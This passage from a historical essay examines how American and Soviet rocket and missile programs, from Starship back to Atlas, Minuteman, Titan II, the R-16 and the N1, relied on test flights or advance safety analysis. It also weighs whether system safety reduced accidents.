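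These tests were expensive in absolute terms. The trade newsletter Payload estimated in early 2024 that a complete Starship cost about $90 million to build. An Atlas at $1.8 million would cost about $18 million in today's money, so each Starship that SpaceX lost cost about five times as much. But the company had enough income to absorb the losses, and its factory was already building the next rocket.

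### Who is in danger

SpaceX can tolerate repeated failures largely because nobody is on board and the area under the rocket's path is mostly sea. It still has to do a good deal of analysis in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, limits the expected number of casualties among the public to one per 10,000 launches. Engineers have to calculate this risk from the rocket's path, its likely failures and where the debris would fall, because no company could launch enough rockets to demonstrate that it meets the limit.

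After the first Starship flight, the FAA required 63 corrective actions. They included repairs to the rocket and the pad, as well as more design reviews, tighter control over changes, and more analysis of safety-critical systems, including the self-destruct, which had taken far too long to break up the vehicle. The reviews, analysis, and change control were much the same measures that the Air Force had adopted for its missiles.

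In January 2025, debris from Starship's seventh flight fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands and slightly damaged a vehicle. The loss of the eighth in March disrupted about 240 airline flights. The FAA let the tests continue, but for the ninth flight it nearly doubled the length of the zone closed to aircraft, to 1,600 nautical miles, and required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic. SpaceX's accounts do not include the part of each test's cost that fell on airlines and their passengers.

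The same company worked differently when it was carrying people. For Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station on a Falcon 9, NASA required that the chance of losing a crew be no more than one in 270. Showing this by flying would have taken 808 missions without a loss. NASA relied instead on hazard analysis, ground tests, and trials of the system that pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket. Astronauts first flew on Crew Dragon in May 2020, after one orbital flight without a crew.

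The Air Force, too, paid the same for an Atlas whether the missile exploded over the Atlantic or beside its crew in a silo, so price alone cannot explain why losses over the Atlantic were easier to accept.

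## Weapons that could not be tested as they would be used

With more money, the Air Force could have flown more missiles, but it still could not have tested them under the conditions of a nuclear war. An officer at Strategic Air Command's headquarters explained the difficulty to a symposium in February 1960. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, defined a missile's overall reliability as the chance that, after the crew presses the button, the missile leaves and its warhead explodes with full force on the target. A complete test of that would have needed:

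- a live warhead, exploding in the open air
- a launch from an operational base, usually far inland, so that spent stages or a stray missile might fall on American towns
- a flight north over the pole, which the Soviet Union might have taken for an attack
- hundreds of missiles launched together, from bases already under nuclear attack

In 1960 the command did not have permission to launch from its operational sites. Its missiles flew from the coasts of Florida and California, and Anderson doubted that these flights reliably showed how a missile based in Wyoming would perform.

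This uncertainty increased the number of missiles needed. Suppose a commander wants a 95 percent chance of destroying a target, and one delivered warhead is enough. If he knows that his missiles work 40 percent of the time, he needs six. But if the 40 percent comes from only 20 test launches, Anderson calculated, he can be 90 percent confident only that the true figure is at least 25 percent. To allow for that, he needs about ten.

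### One live shot

The United States came closest to a complete test on 6 May 1962, in an operation called Frigate Bird. The submarine USS *Ethan Allen*, submerged in the Pacific, launched a Polaris missile toward Christmas Island. *The Polaris program*, published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, reports that the missile came from the Navy's stockpile. The warhead flew about 1,020 nautical miles and exploded at 11,000 feet, according to Perriman's *Frigate Bird* (2021). Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* puts the yield at 600 kilotons and calls Frigate Bird the only American test of an operational ballistic missile with a live warhead.

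Frigate Bird showed that the whole sequence could work, from launch to explosion. But one success in one attempt shows with 95 percent confidence only that reliability is at least 5 percent. The test was also weak evidence about ICBMs, because its Polaris missile flew only about a third of the shortest intercontinental distance. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles re-enters the atmosphere at nearly 15,000 feet per second, and an ICBM at nearly 25,000. Each pound of an ICBM's re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects the warhead, therefore has almost three times as much energy to lose.

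In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After that, neither superpower could run another test like Frigate Bird without breaking the treaty. The ban came more than a year after the Air Force's first safety specification for whole missile systems, so it cannot explain why the Air Force adopted system safety.

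Engineers could still test warheads by exploding them underground, and they needed to. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reports that in each of its first three tests, a new Minuteman warhead released much less energy than its designers had predicted. The designers changed it, and the fourth test reached full yield. Trial and error fixed the design, but the warheads tested had not just been through a launch and re-entry, as they would have been in use.

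The ban also left engineers with little data on very strong blasts. At the time of the last atmospheric tests, targets were about a tenth as strong as later silos. Engineers had few measurements above 200 pounds per square inch, but experts generally thought a Minuteman silo could withstand 2,000. Nobody ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. In December 1965 the Air Force began using conventional explosives to test the strength of Minuteman launch sites in Wyoming.

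### Seven seconds from a working silo

In November 1964 McNamara approved Project Long Life, a plan to launch three Minuteman missiles from operational silos at Ellsworth Air Force Base, South Dakota. Each missile would carry only enough propellant for seven seconds of flight, and its upper stages and re-entry vehicle would be inert. The launches could test the crew, the silo and the ignition of the first stage, but almost nothing that happens later in a flight.

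The first launch, on 1 March 1965, succeeded. Strategic Air Command's chronology lists no launch of the other two missiles. The command then tried the same kind of launch with the newer Minuteman II at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and failed three times, on 19 October 1966, 28 October 1966 and 14 August 1968. The chronology does not give the causes of these failures.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each Minuteman II had an 80 percent chance of launching successfully, all three launches would fail in only about one of every 125 such series. Either the missiles and silos at Grand Forks were less reliable than that, or the changes that shortened the flight caused the failures.

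There is some evidence that the missiles themselves had serious problems in service. An article by Andrew and Alexander Cockburn in The New York Review of Books (1980) quotes the memoir of Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who attended a Pentagon meeting in January 1967. The director of the Minuteman program admitted at the meeting that about 40 percent of the new missiles were out of action, and further questioning established that their guidance systems had failed. This does not show that guidance faults stopped the launches at Grand Forks.

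The Air Force also looked for a way to fly a missile the full distance from an inland silo. In June 1972, at Vandenberg, it successfully tested a system that would let controllers destroy a Minuteman II if it strayed. But Congress refused to fund the flights, which would have crossed several western states.

Crews instead rehearsed every step of a launch except ignition. The Air Force ran five such tests between 1970 and 1973, then replaced them with electronic simulations. In the first simulation, in early 1974, 11 missiles at Ellsworth responded correctly to launch commands from the ground and from an aircraft. Strategic Air Command did launch Minutemen in pairs at Vandenberg, starting in February 1964, but by 1967 it had 1,000 of the missiles.

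### How engineers filled the gaps

Most of the evidence about missiles in service came from flights at Vandenberg, in California. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the Air Force picked a missile at random and had its crew bring it to full readiness in its own silo. A missile that did not reach full readiness counted as a failure. If it did, the Air Force moved it to Vandenberg, where a randomly chosen crew fired it from a test silo. Technicians had replaced the warheads with instruments, which broadcast measurements as the re-entry vehicles fell toward Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. A new type of ICBM typically had 25 to 30 such flights at first, then five to ten a year to check whether storage had affected the missiles.

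Random selection prevented the Air Force from sending only its best missiles, but the tests did not include each missile's own silo, with its wiring and door. Engineers had to assume that this silo would have launched the missile as well as the one in California did, and that moving the missile had neither repaired nor damaged anything.

They had to make similar assumptions for the other partial tests:

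| Partial test | What it measured | What engineers had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal without ignition | Whether commands reached the missile | The engine would then ignite |
| Guidance system shaken on the ground | How often it broke | The shaking resembled a real flight |
| Underground nuclear explosion | The warhead's yield | Launch and re-entry would not change it |
| Small models in laboratories | Heat and forces during re-entry | The results applied to a full-size vehicle |
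| Conventional explosives | The strength of a silo | A nuclear blast would act on it in the same way |
| Launches in pairs | Whether two missiles could leave together | Hundreds could too |

Flights could check some of these assumptions, including those behind the laboratory work on re-entry. No single laboratory device reproduced the whole event. The wind tunnels of the mid-1950s reached Mach 7 to 10, about half the speed of an ICBM. Shock tubes, in which compressed gas bursts through a thin barrier, produced faster and hotter conditions, but only briefly. Engineers also used light-gas guns. A powder charge drove a plug down a barrel of hydrogen or helium until the compressed gas burst a barrier and shot out a small model. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, these guns were soon firing models at more than 25,000 feet per second. If a re-entry vehicle designed from this work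 survived the fall to Kwajalein, engineers had good reason to trust the combined laboratory results.

No flight test could check whether hundreds of warheads would interfere with one another. An explosion near a silo would fill the air with radiation, violent winds and dust, and a second warhead arriving minutes later would hit that dust at about six kilometers per second. Bunn and Tsipis assumed such interference would destroy 5 percent of the second wave of warheads and make the rest less accurate, but they offered these numbers as rough guesses.

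### Whether missiles would be as accurate in war

The longest dispute was over accuracy. A half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 meters of a Minuteman silo to destroy it, though accuracy mattered little for an attack on a city.

Missiles can miss in two ways. They scatter around an average point, and engineers describe the scatter by the radius of the circle that contains half the impacts. The average point may also lie away from the target, and this distance is the bias. If there is no bias and the scatter is even in all directions, the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo is:

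1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *c* is the radius of the circle. For a Soviet warhead of the early 1980s, with *r* at 300 meters and *c* at 250, this gives 63 percent, the same figure that Bunn and Tsipis report. Bias lowers it:

| Bias (meters) | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 49% |
| 300 | 35% |

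A small bias therefore hardly matters, but a large one could ruin an attack, because an error shared by many warheads does not average out the way random misses do over 2,000 warheads. The attacker would discover the size of the bias only during the war.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised presidents, argued in The New York Review of Books that test flights could not remove the bias on wartime paths. A missile's instruments cannot sense gravity, so its computer relies on a map of the Earth's gravitational field. Garwin said that when test missiles missed, engineers adjusted the gyroscopes and other instruments until they hit. But the bias changed whenever a new model flew the same range or the same model flew a slightly different range, and nobody had ever calculated the new bias beforehand.

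The adjustment could be dangerous. Suppose an error in the gravity map makes missiles land 200 meters to the left of their target at Kwajalein. Engineers do not know the cause, so they adjust a gyroscope to move the missiles 200 meters right, and the tests go well. On the path to a Soviet silo, the map's error happens to send missiles 200 meters right, so with the adjustment they miss by 400 meters. The engineers followed fly-fix-fly but fixed the wrong cause, and more flights over the same range would not reveal the mistake.

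Weather raised a similar problem, because Kwajalein has some of the calmest air in the world. According to the Cockburns, experts had estimated that a jet stream of 180 knots could by itself push a re-entry vehicle 1,065 feet (about 325 meters) off target.

Colonel Alan MacLaren replied for the Pentagon, where he worked in the office for strategic and space systems. He accepted that gravity and the atmosphere affected accuracy but called them "unimportant if we have done our homework right". He said engineers understood them well enough for missiles to destroy silos.

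Garwin and MacLaren disagreed about whether engineers could predict how far a missile would miss its target on a new path before flying it. Flights could partly test this. In May 1970 Strategic Air Command fired a Minuteman II to a new target area near Oeno Island, in the southeast Pacific. If engineers had written down a prediction beforehand and the missile had landed close to it, the result would have been good evidence for MacLaren. The command recorded the flight as successful but did not publish the miss distance. Accuracy data were among the government's most closely guarded secrets, so outsiders could not settle the question.

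Garwin had unexpected support from James Schlesinger, who as secretary of defense told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that flights from the western test range were "not really very helpful" for judging accuracy against the Soviet Union. Schlesinger had a reason to stress the doubts about accuracy, because he wanted to reassure the senators that neither side could be confident of destroying the other's missiles in a surprise attack. Even so, according to Holland and Hoover, analysts did not really take up the issue until 1981 and 1982, late in the debate over the new MX missile.

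Bunn and Tsipis took a middle position. They thought peacetime tests could remove the largest biases in the guidance system, but not those from gravity, weather or mistaken target positions. They could not rule out a total bias well over 100 meters. They also thought the scatter in a real attack could easily be 10 percent wider than in tests, which alone would cut the share of silos destroyed by two warheads each from 72 percent to 66 percent. If reliability, yield, silo strength and interference between warheads also turned out badly for the attacker, the share would fall to 45 percent, even without any bias.

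The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the dispute in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He asks whether any technical facts are "genuinely insulated from politics" (quoted in Loukissas, *Reading Response*, 2006). MacKenzie argued that a test counts as evidence about war only if people accept that test conditions and war are similar enough, which cannot be settled from the test data. He found that people who relied on the missiles without having built them were the most confident in them. Guidance engineers knew more of the weaknesses, and opponents of the missiles were the most doubtful.

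Both camps also had interests at stake. Accuracy was the Air Force's main advantage over the Navy's submarines, and doubts about accuracy helped critics of the MX. The missiles' accuracy was still a matter of fact, but officials' confidence is weak evidence of where the warheads would have landed.

### Working on command and staying safe

Whether a missile would work and whether it would stay safe were separate questions. Suppose the Air Force had been free to fire 100 armed missiles over the pole, and all had worked. It could then have claimed, with 95 percent confidence, that its missiles were at least 97 percent reliable. But it would have learned almost nothing about whether the other 900 would stay safe through years of lightning, fires and maintenance mistakes.

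Missiles on alert provided better evidence about safety, but it accumulated slowly. If a force of 1,000 missiles went ten years without an unintended launch, that would show, at the same confidence, only that such launches happen across the force less often than about once every three years.

The Air Force could also make up for unreliable missiles by buying more of them. In another of Anderson's examples, destroying 200 targets takes 400 surviving missiles if 80 percent work, and 1,200 if only 40 percent do. But if each missile carries the same risk of an accident, tripling the number of missiles also triples the expected number of accidents. Anderson asked for more realistic launches because he worried that missiles would fail to work, while the committee that studied Minuteman the next year asked for analysis and locks because it feared a launch nobody had ordered.

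Engineers could test a weapon's protection against accidents one piece at a time. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits three principles with preventing accidental nuclear explosions. Isolation means putting barriers between the detonators and any stray electricity. Incompatibility means that the weapon responds only to a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. Inoperability means that a part the weapon needs in order to explode fails in a fire or crash before the barriers do. Engineers can burn the part in a furnace or feed the circuit false signals without exploding anything, but they have to assume they have thought of every kind of accident.

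A lock could also stick shut when the crew needed it to open. If that happened in one launch out of 100, a force of 1,000 missiles would lose the use of about ten, and the Air Force could buy ten more. Extra missiles would not make up for a lock that failed to stop an unintended launch.

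## Whether the Soviet program shows another way

The Soviet program suggests that large losses alone don't push engineers away from trial and error. The Soviet Union built similar missiles in the same years, in just as much of a hurry, and lost many of them, yet it kept using trial and error. Its military customer, designers and factories all belonged to one state, which could keep an accident secret.

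Much of the insider account of the Soviet program comes from Boris Chertok's four-volume memoir, *Rockets and People* (2011). Chertok was a senior deputy to Sergei Korolev, who designed the first Soviet ICBM and began work on the rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon. Chertok warned readers that his books were not strict historical research.

### The R-7

Stalin formally started work on an intercontinental missile in February 1953, according to historian Asif Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*. That was more than a year before the US Air Force committed to Atlas. The resulting missile, the R-7, burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, as Atlas did, and had four boosters strapped around a central rocket.

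| Date in 1957 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May | One booster broke away and the missile was lost after about 100 seconds |
| 9–11 June | Three launch attempts ended on the pad, and engineers found wrongly set valves |
| 12 July | The missile began to spin, and all four boosters came off at 33 seconds |
| 21 August | Flew 6,500 km, but the dummy warhead broke up on re-entry |
| 7 September | Flew the full distance, but the dummy warhead broke up again |
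| 4 October | Put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit |

This was fly-fix-fly, and it worked about as well as it did for the Americans, who lost their first two Atlas missiles the same year. According to Siddiqi, officials told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev the day after the May flight that the rocket had flown perfectly for 70 seconds. Investigators later found that fuel had leaked from a pump and that the booster had been on fire almost from liftoff. The engineers fitted heat shields to the next missile. Chertok recalls that nobody was too upset, because 100 seconds was an achievement for a first flight and the launch pad had survived.

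The R-7 remained unreliable for years. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, the Soviet Union had launched 16 R-7s with the kind of third stage he needed to reach orbit, and eight of them had failed. In March and April 1964, Korolev's bureau lost four Moon and Venus probes in a row.

### The R-16 explosion

The R-7 took too long to prepare for launch to be a good weapon. Its rival, Mikhail Yangel's R-16, used propellants that could stay in the missile and ignited on contact with each other. On 24 October 1960 the first R-16 exploded on its pad at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan. The explosion, which became known as the Nedelin catastrophe, killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who was in charge of the test.

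RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from documents and eyewitness accounts:

1. The first launch had been due in July 1961. Nedelin brought it forward to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. Yangel sent the missile to the range with many technical problems unsolved.
2. On 23 October the crew fuelled the missile. Everyone without a task was supposed to leave, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. The range's commander, General Konstantin Gerchik, could not enforce the rule against his own superior. Fuel was leaking at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers accepted.
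3. Technicians sent a command to burst the membranes in the second stage's oxidizer line. Because of flaws in the control panel, the command burst membranes in the first stage's fuel line instead. These membranes kept corrosive propellant away from the engines, so the missile could now stay fuelled for only two days. Minutes later, explosive charges on one engine's valves fired by themselves, and a unit that distributed electric power failed.
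4. The crew had no procedure for draining the missile, and draining would have made it unfit for another attempt. Gerchik later claimed that his team proposed it anyway and that their superiors refused. Technicians began replacing the valves and the power unit on the fuelled missile.
5. On 24 October the Kremlin telephoned at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. After another delay, Nedelin drove to the pad and sat on a chair less than 20 meters from the missile. Other officials followed him.
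6. Short of time, the crew ran several tests at once. They left the sequencer, a switch that turned on the missile's systems in order, in the position it should reach after launch. By the time the control bunker noticed, the batteries on both stages were live and the second stage's membranes had been burst.
7. Someone in the bunker agreed that the sequencer should go back to zero. On the way, it triggered a command that opened the valve for the second-stage engine. The engine ignited and burned through the fuel tank below it. It was half an hour before the planned launch, and about 250 people were around the missile.

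The command that killed them was a backup, meant to ensure that the second stage ignited in flight. On the ground, any one of three protections normally kept it harmless: the batteries were off, the membranes were intact, or the sequencer was at zero. By that evening the crew had removed the first two, so a routine correction to the sequencer ignited the engine. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* blames a bad wiring connection, but the Soviet investigators blamed the design of the control system, which allowed the valve to open during preparations.

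An engineer with the wiring diagram could have found this hazard by checking what the switch would turn on as it moved back. By one account, the only draft of the diagram was with an engineer whom guards had kept off the pad.

The best-documented death toll is 92. An official list prepared within days named 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the launch site. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

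Yangel survived because he had left the pad to smoke a cigarette. A colleague had gone with him, hoping to persuade him to delay the launch.

### What the investigators changed

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, later the Soviet leader, to investigate. Brezhnev told the staff that he did not intend to punish anyone, because the guilty had "been punished already". (*Nedelin catastrophe*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that a man named I. A. Doroshenko was held responsible anyway.)

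The commission concluded that the managers had been too confident in the missile's safety and had made decisions without thorough analysis. System safety engineers in the United States were making similar criticisms. The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. It also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days so that test launches could resume in November.

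These recommendations mostly corrected the R-16 and the way crews handled it. They would have made the same accident much less likely, as a good fly-fix-fly repair should. But the rules already required people to stay away from a fuelled missile, and the commission could not easily write a procedure that would make a marshal obey them. The R-16 later entered service, and the Soviet Union began placing some in silos in 1963. A full record of its later test flights would help show how much the engineers had learned, but the accident happened before the missile's first flight.

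Secrecy limited who else could learn from the accident. The newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of the other dead to give the same explanation. At first, officials would not tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients. The Soviet public learned the truth only in 1989, from the magazine *Ogonyok*.

An American reconnaissance satellite photographed the damaged pad within weeks. Rumors of a huge explosion reached Western journalists, but American intelligence officers did not disclose their pictures, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica. American engineers were then developing the Titan II, which also used poisonous propellants that ignited on contact, but they could not have learned about the sequencer from a photograph of the burned pad.

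Secrecy was less complete inside the Soviet program. Korolev heard about the explosion the same night, and several organizations that had worked on the R-16 were also working on Gagarin's spacecraft. Engineers who needed the lesson could therefore have heard it, though perhaps in less detail than a published report would have given.

### A moon rocket without a test stand

The N1, the Soviet counterpart to NASA's Saturn V, shows how much Soviet engineers still relied on test flights at the end of the 1960s. It flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time while its first stage was still firing. That stage had 30 engines, and engineers had never fired the complete stage on the ground.

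Chertok describes the argument over this decision. A plan for a test stand disappeared from a draft government decree, with Korolev's consent. Korolev wanted to avoid the great expense of new stands and hoped that firing engines one at a time on existing stands would be enough. Leonid Voskresenskiy, his deputy for testing, demanded a stand for every stage. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the main test center near Moscow, agreed with Voskresenskiy but explained that the first stage was too large to transport, so workers assembled it at the launch range. To test it, the program would have to build a stand there, build a second factory near Moscow, or give up one of its two launch pads.

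Engineers did fire full-scale test versions of the upper stages on the ground. They ran the third-stage version three times and the second-stage version, which had eight engines, once.

Testing the first stage's 30 engines individually looked reasonable because the rocket could complete its mission without four of them. When one engine failed, a monitoring system shut down the engine opposite to keep the thrust even, so the rocket could survive two separate failures. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 will work on only 74 percent of flights, but two or fewer will fail on 99.7 percent. This assumes that the engines fail independently and that the monitoring system shuts down only failed engines and those opposite them.

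On the first flight, on 21 February 1969, neither assumption held:

1. As the engines started, small explosive charges opened their fuel valves and sent a ripple of current through the cables. The monitoring system took the ripple for a pump spinning too fast. It shut down a healthy engine and then the one opposite.
2. Vibration broke one sensor pipe after 6 seconds and another after 25. Hot gas mixed with leaking kerosene, and the mixture caught fire.
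3. After 68 seconds the fire burned through the insulation of power cables that ran beside the sensor wires. Stray current reached the monitoring system, which shut down the other 28 engines almost at once.

The rocket fell 52 kilometers from the pad. A protective device had destroyed it, as had happened to the Titan I that exploded on its pad in August 1959. Testing one engine at a time could not have shown how the device would destroy the rocket.

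Chertok considered the loss "the logical result of our economizing" on the test stand. He is probably right that firing the whole stage would have exposed the false shutdown. It might well have broken the pipes too, though a stage bolted to a stand does not vibrate exactly as it does in flight. But Chertok's own specialists had developed the monitoring system, so he had some reason to stress a decision Korolev had made before his death in 1966.

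Chertok also describes a cheaper test that the program had skipped. After the crash, engineers reproduced the electrical ripple in a laboratory, using the real cables and monitoring equipment. They had planned a stand for testing all the rocket's electrical systems together, but it was not ready before the launch. Factories delivered equipment for the test stands much later than equipment for the flight rockets, because officials strictly enforced only the flight deadlines. Chertok writes that everyone thought this was wrong but nobody could change it.

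The repairs were typical of fly-fix-fly. Engineers separated the cables, wrapped the engines in asbestos and stopped one type of sensor from shutting engines down. They set aside rocket No. 4 for improvements they had not had time to make on the first two flight rockets, and launched No. 5 without them. On 3 July 1969, No. 5 fell back onto its launch pad and destroyed the pad. Two more N1s failed, in June 1971 and November 1972, before the government canceled the program.

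### Why the losses did not force a change

One explanation is that the Soviet state could absorb its losses and hide them. The Titan I silo explosion of December 1960 injured nobody but still led to Senate hearings. The R-16 explosion six weeks earlier had killed 92 people, and no Soviet legislator or journalist could ask why. It halted work on Gagarin's spacecraft for just over two weeks.

Secrecy explains the lack of outside pressure, but the people in charge knew what had happened and had lost colleagues. They lacked someone who had the authority to stop a launch but no stake in carrying it out. A temporary State Commission supervised each test program. Nedelin, whose forces would receive the R-16, chaired that missile's commission, and Yangel, who had designed it, was one of his deputies. The US Air Force was also in a hurry, but its contracts let it require safety analysis.

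The N1's commission worked in much the same way nine years later. General Aleksandr Kurushin, the range commander, objected to the first launch because the rocket and its ground equipment had too many unresolved faults. During a break in the meeting, the rocket's chief designer and the minister who chaired the commission pressed the commander of the missile forces to have the objection withdrawn. Kurushin gave in after they promised to correct the faults before launch.

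However, Soviet engineers also tested hardware on the ground. For the N1 they built a laboratory to test its structural strength, and the main load-bearing part of the first stage broke in ten successive tests before a redesigned version held. They also took precautions before flying a nuclear warhead. In February 1956 they launched an R-5M, a shorter-range missile, with a live atomic warhead, more than six years before the American Polaris test in the Pacific. They had already flown the missile up to 17 times in 1955 and four more times in January 1956. These flights were too few to rule out the missile going off course, but the engineers had also fitted a system to cut off its engines if it did, and a team stood by to judge its path as it flew.

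This suggests that in both countries the prospect of a nuclear accident led engineers to take precautions that ordinary losses did not. But this is only one case, and Soviet engineers may have taken similar care elsewhere that historians have not yet described.

Differences in funding make the comparison harder to interpret. NASA could afford to fire the Saturn V's first stage on the ground before flying it. Korolev was competing for funds with military missiles and two rival heavy-rocket designs. Chertok admits that the program understated its costs to the government because officials had warned that the real figures would frighten the leadership. The deadlines were also unrealistic. In 1963 a minister told Chertok that a Moon landing would take six or seven years, but the plan allowed about four.

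The Soviet record is good evidence that heavy losses are not enough to make a program replace trial and error with analysis in advance. It is weaker evidence about what else was needed. The N1 had neither a customer that could insist on more ground testing nor the money to pay for it, and its four failures cannot show which lack mattered more.

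## Whether analysis in advance reduced accidents

If system safety prevented accidents, systems designed under the new requirements should have had fewer. The Air Force has the longest record for checking this, but that record covers its aircraft, which came under the requirements in 1963.

### The long fall in aircraft accidents

The table gives the rate of major accidents in selected years. The early figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and Aviation Week. The 1975 figure, which covers all the services, comes from GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety*. The range for 1993 to 2002 comes from the Air Force's ten-year review, *Air Force Safety* (2003). The latest figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rising Safety* and Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

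| Year | Major accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 44.22 |
| 1958 | 10.4 |
| 1959 | below 10 |
| 1975 (all services) | about 4.3 |
| 1983 | below 2 |
| 1993–2002 | between 1.13 and 1.60 |
| 2013 | 1.13 |
| 2014 (preliminary) | 0.44 |
| 2020 | 1.34 |
| 2023 (crewed aircraft) | 1.18 |

Between 1947 and 2023 the accident rate fell by about 43 per 100,000 hours. At least 34 of that drop, or about 80 percent, had occurred by 1959, four years before the Air Force required system safety on aircraft. Fly-fix-fly, better training and more mature jet engines must have caused most of that early drop.

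The percentage decline in the rate also slowed, from about 12 percent a year between 1947 and 1959 to 6 or 7 percent a year between 1959 and 1983, and to little more than 1 percent a year after that. The slowdown isn't evidence that system safety failed, because engineers and commanders make the easy improvements first, and the decline might have slowed even more without it.

New requirements also take years to affect a fleet. *The Safest Year* (Mehuron, 1997) charts a fall in the accident rate across all the services from 1958 to 1996, interrupted only by a brief rise in the mid-1960s. That rise came just after the new requirement, but nearly all the aircraft then flying were older designs. The delay also makes it hard to credit the requirement with the decline before 1975. Fighters with formal safety programs, such as the Navy's F-14, were only beginning to reach squadrons in numbers by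 then, and the rate was already down to about 4.3.

The recent figures are too noisy to reveal a small effect. The Air Force destroyed ten aircraft in accidents in 2023, a rate of 0.58 per 100,000 flying hours, which implies about 1.7 million hours flown. If the accident rate of 1.18 covers the same hours, there were about 20 major accidents. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by four or five, which would put the rate anywhere between 0.9 and 1.4. The definition of a major accident has also changed since 2002, when it included any accident that cost $1 million or more.

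Trial and error was still reducing accidents in the 1990s. Engine failures caused many F-15 and F-16 crashes in the middle of the decade, until an extensive program of engine improvements reduced them.

### Two Navy fighters

The Air Force Safety Agency offers a more direct comparison between two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, had 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flight hours caused by material failure. The F-14, whose airframe had such a program, had 5.77, or 39 percent fewer.

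The agency itself warns that these numbers do not prove the program's merit. The F-14 was a newer design by a different contractor, with better technology to draw on, and the two aircraft flew in different conditions.

The difference in age could explain the whole gap. If accidents were falling by 6.5 percent a year anyway, a 39 percent reduction would take between seven and eight years, and the F-14 entered service more than a decade after the F-4. The F-4 kept flying through the 1970s, however, so the average dates of the two aircraft's flights were less than a decade apart. A better test would separate airframe failures from engine failures. The program covered the airframe, so if it worked, the F-14's advantage should be larger there. The agency gives only the combined rates.

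The Navy later made 66 safety changes to the F-14, which shows that the program also left many hazards uncorrected. Analysts may have known about some of these hazards and accepted them at first, but they probably missed others.

### Minuteman and the liquid-fuel missiles

Minuteman, which had a contractual safety program, seems never to have exploded in an operational silo, whereas Atlas F missiles did. But the Atlas F explosions all happened during rehearsals with liquid oxygen, which Minuteman did not use, so Minuteman would have avoided them even without fault-tree analysis. The Air Force had chosen solid fuel about four years before it put safety analysis into the contract.

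To separate the effect of analysis from that of solid fuel, the comparison has to use a danger that solid fuel did not remove, such as unintended launch. Nobody has launched a Minuteman, Atlas or Titan by accident, though engineers designed the Atlas and Titan before Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree. With no accidental launches to compare, the record cannot show a benefit from the analysis. Minuteman may have needed the extra protection more, because it was ready to fly at all times.

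Analysis did not find or remove every danger on Minuteman. On 5 December 1964, two airmen were repairing the security alarm in a silo near Ellsworth Air Force Base when a small rocket below the re-entry vehicle fired. The vehicle, with its warhead, fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. The warhead did not explode, and nobody was hurt. Electrical work on one system had apparently set off an explosive device in another, the kind of interface hazard that fault trees were supposed to expose. A similar fall beside tanks of liquid propellant could have destroyed the silo.

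### Searcy and Damascus

The Titan II, which had the deadliest accident of any American missile, remained in service until 1987, so its record shows how safe a liquid-fuel missile was after system safety had become routine.

On 9 August 1965, 55 people were in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, most of them construction workers strengthening it against attack. The Air Force had removed the warhead but left the propellants in the missile. According to the Air Force's investigation, a welding rod damaged a high-pressure hydraulic line, and the escaping fluid caught fire. Smoke filled the silo, the lights went out, and all but two of the people inside died. The missile did not explode, so its liquid propellants did not cause the deaths. A similar fire could have happened during construction around a Minuteman.

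An engineer could have foreseen this danger by asking what would burn if a welder hit a hydraulic line, and how 55 people would get out. But the early safety specifications did not clearly require anyone to ask those questions about a refit. The Air Force added refits to its general specification ten months after the Searcy fire, perhaps in response to that fire, the earlier explosion at Altus, or both.

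The second disaster, which is harder to excuse, began on 18 September 1980, when a technician working on a Titan II near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. The socket fell 70 to 80 feet, bounced and pierced the missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded more than eight hours later, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.

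The Air Force knew the general hazard. Engineers had chosen propellants that ignite on contact with each other, and an oxidizer leak at a Titan II silo in Kansas had killed two airmen in 1978. It is less clear whether any analyst had considered a falling tool. Someone who looked at the gap between the work platform and the missile could have asked what might fall through it, and a cover over the gap or a tether on the tool would have been a cheap remedy.

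The Titan II's basic design predates the first missile safety exhibit, so neither accident is a fair test of designing safety in from the start. The Damascus accident does count against the later practice of doing safety work throughout a system's life, because the Defense Department had been calling for such work for 11 years by 1980, and a dropped tool could still destroy a silo.

The warhead's failure to explode is weak evidence that analysis in advance helped. The warhead was an old design without the systematic electrical isolation that weapons engineers introduced in the 1970s, and luck may have helped prevent an explosion.

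### Accidents that did not happen

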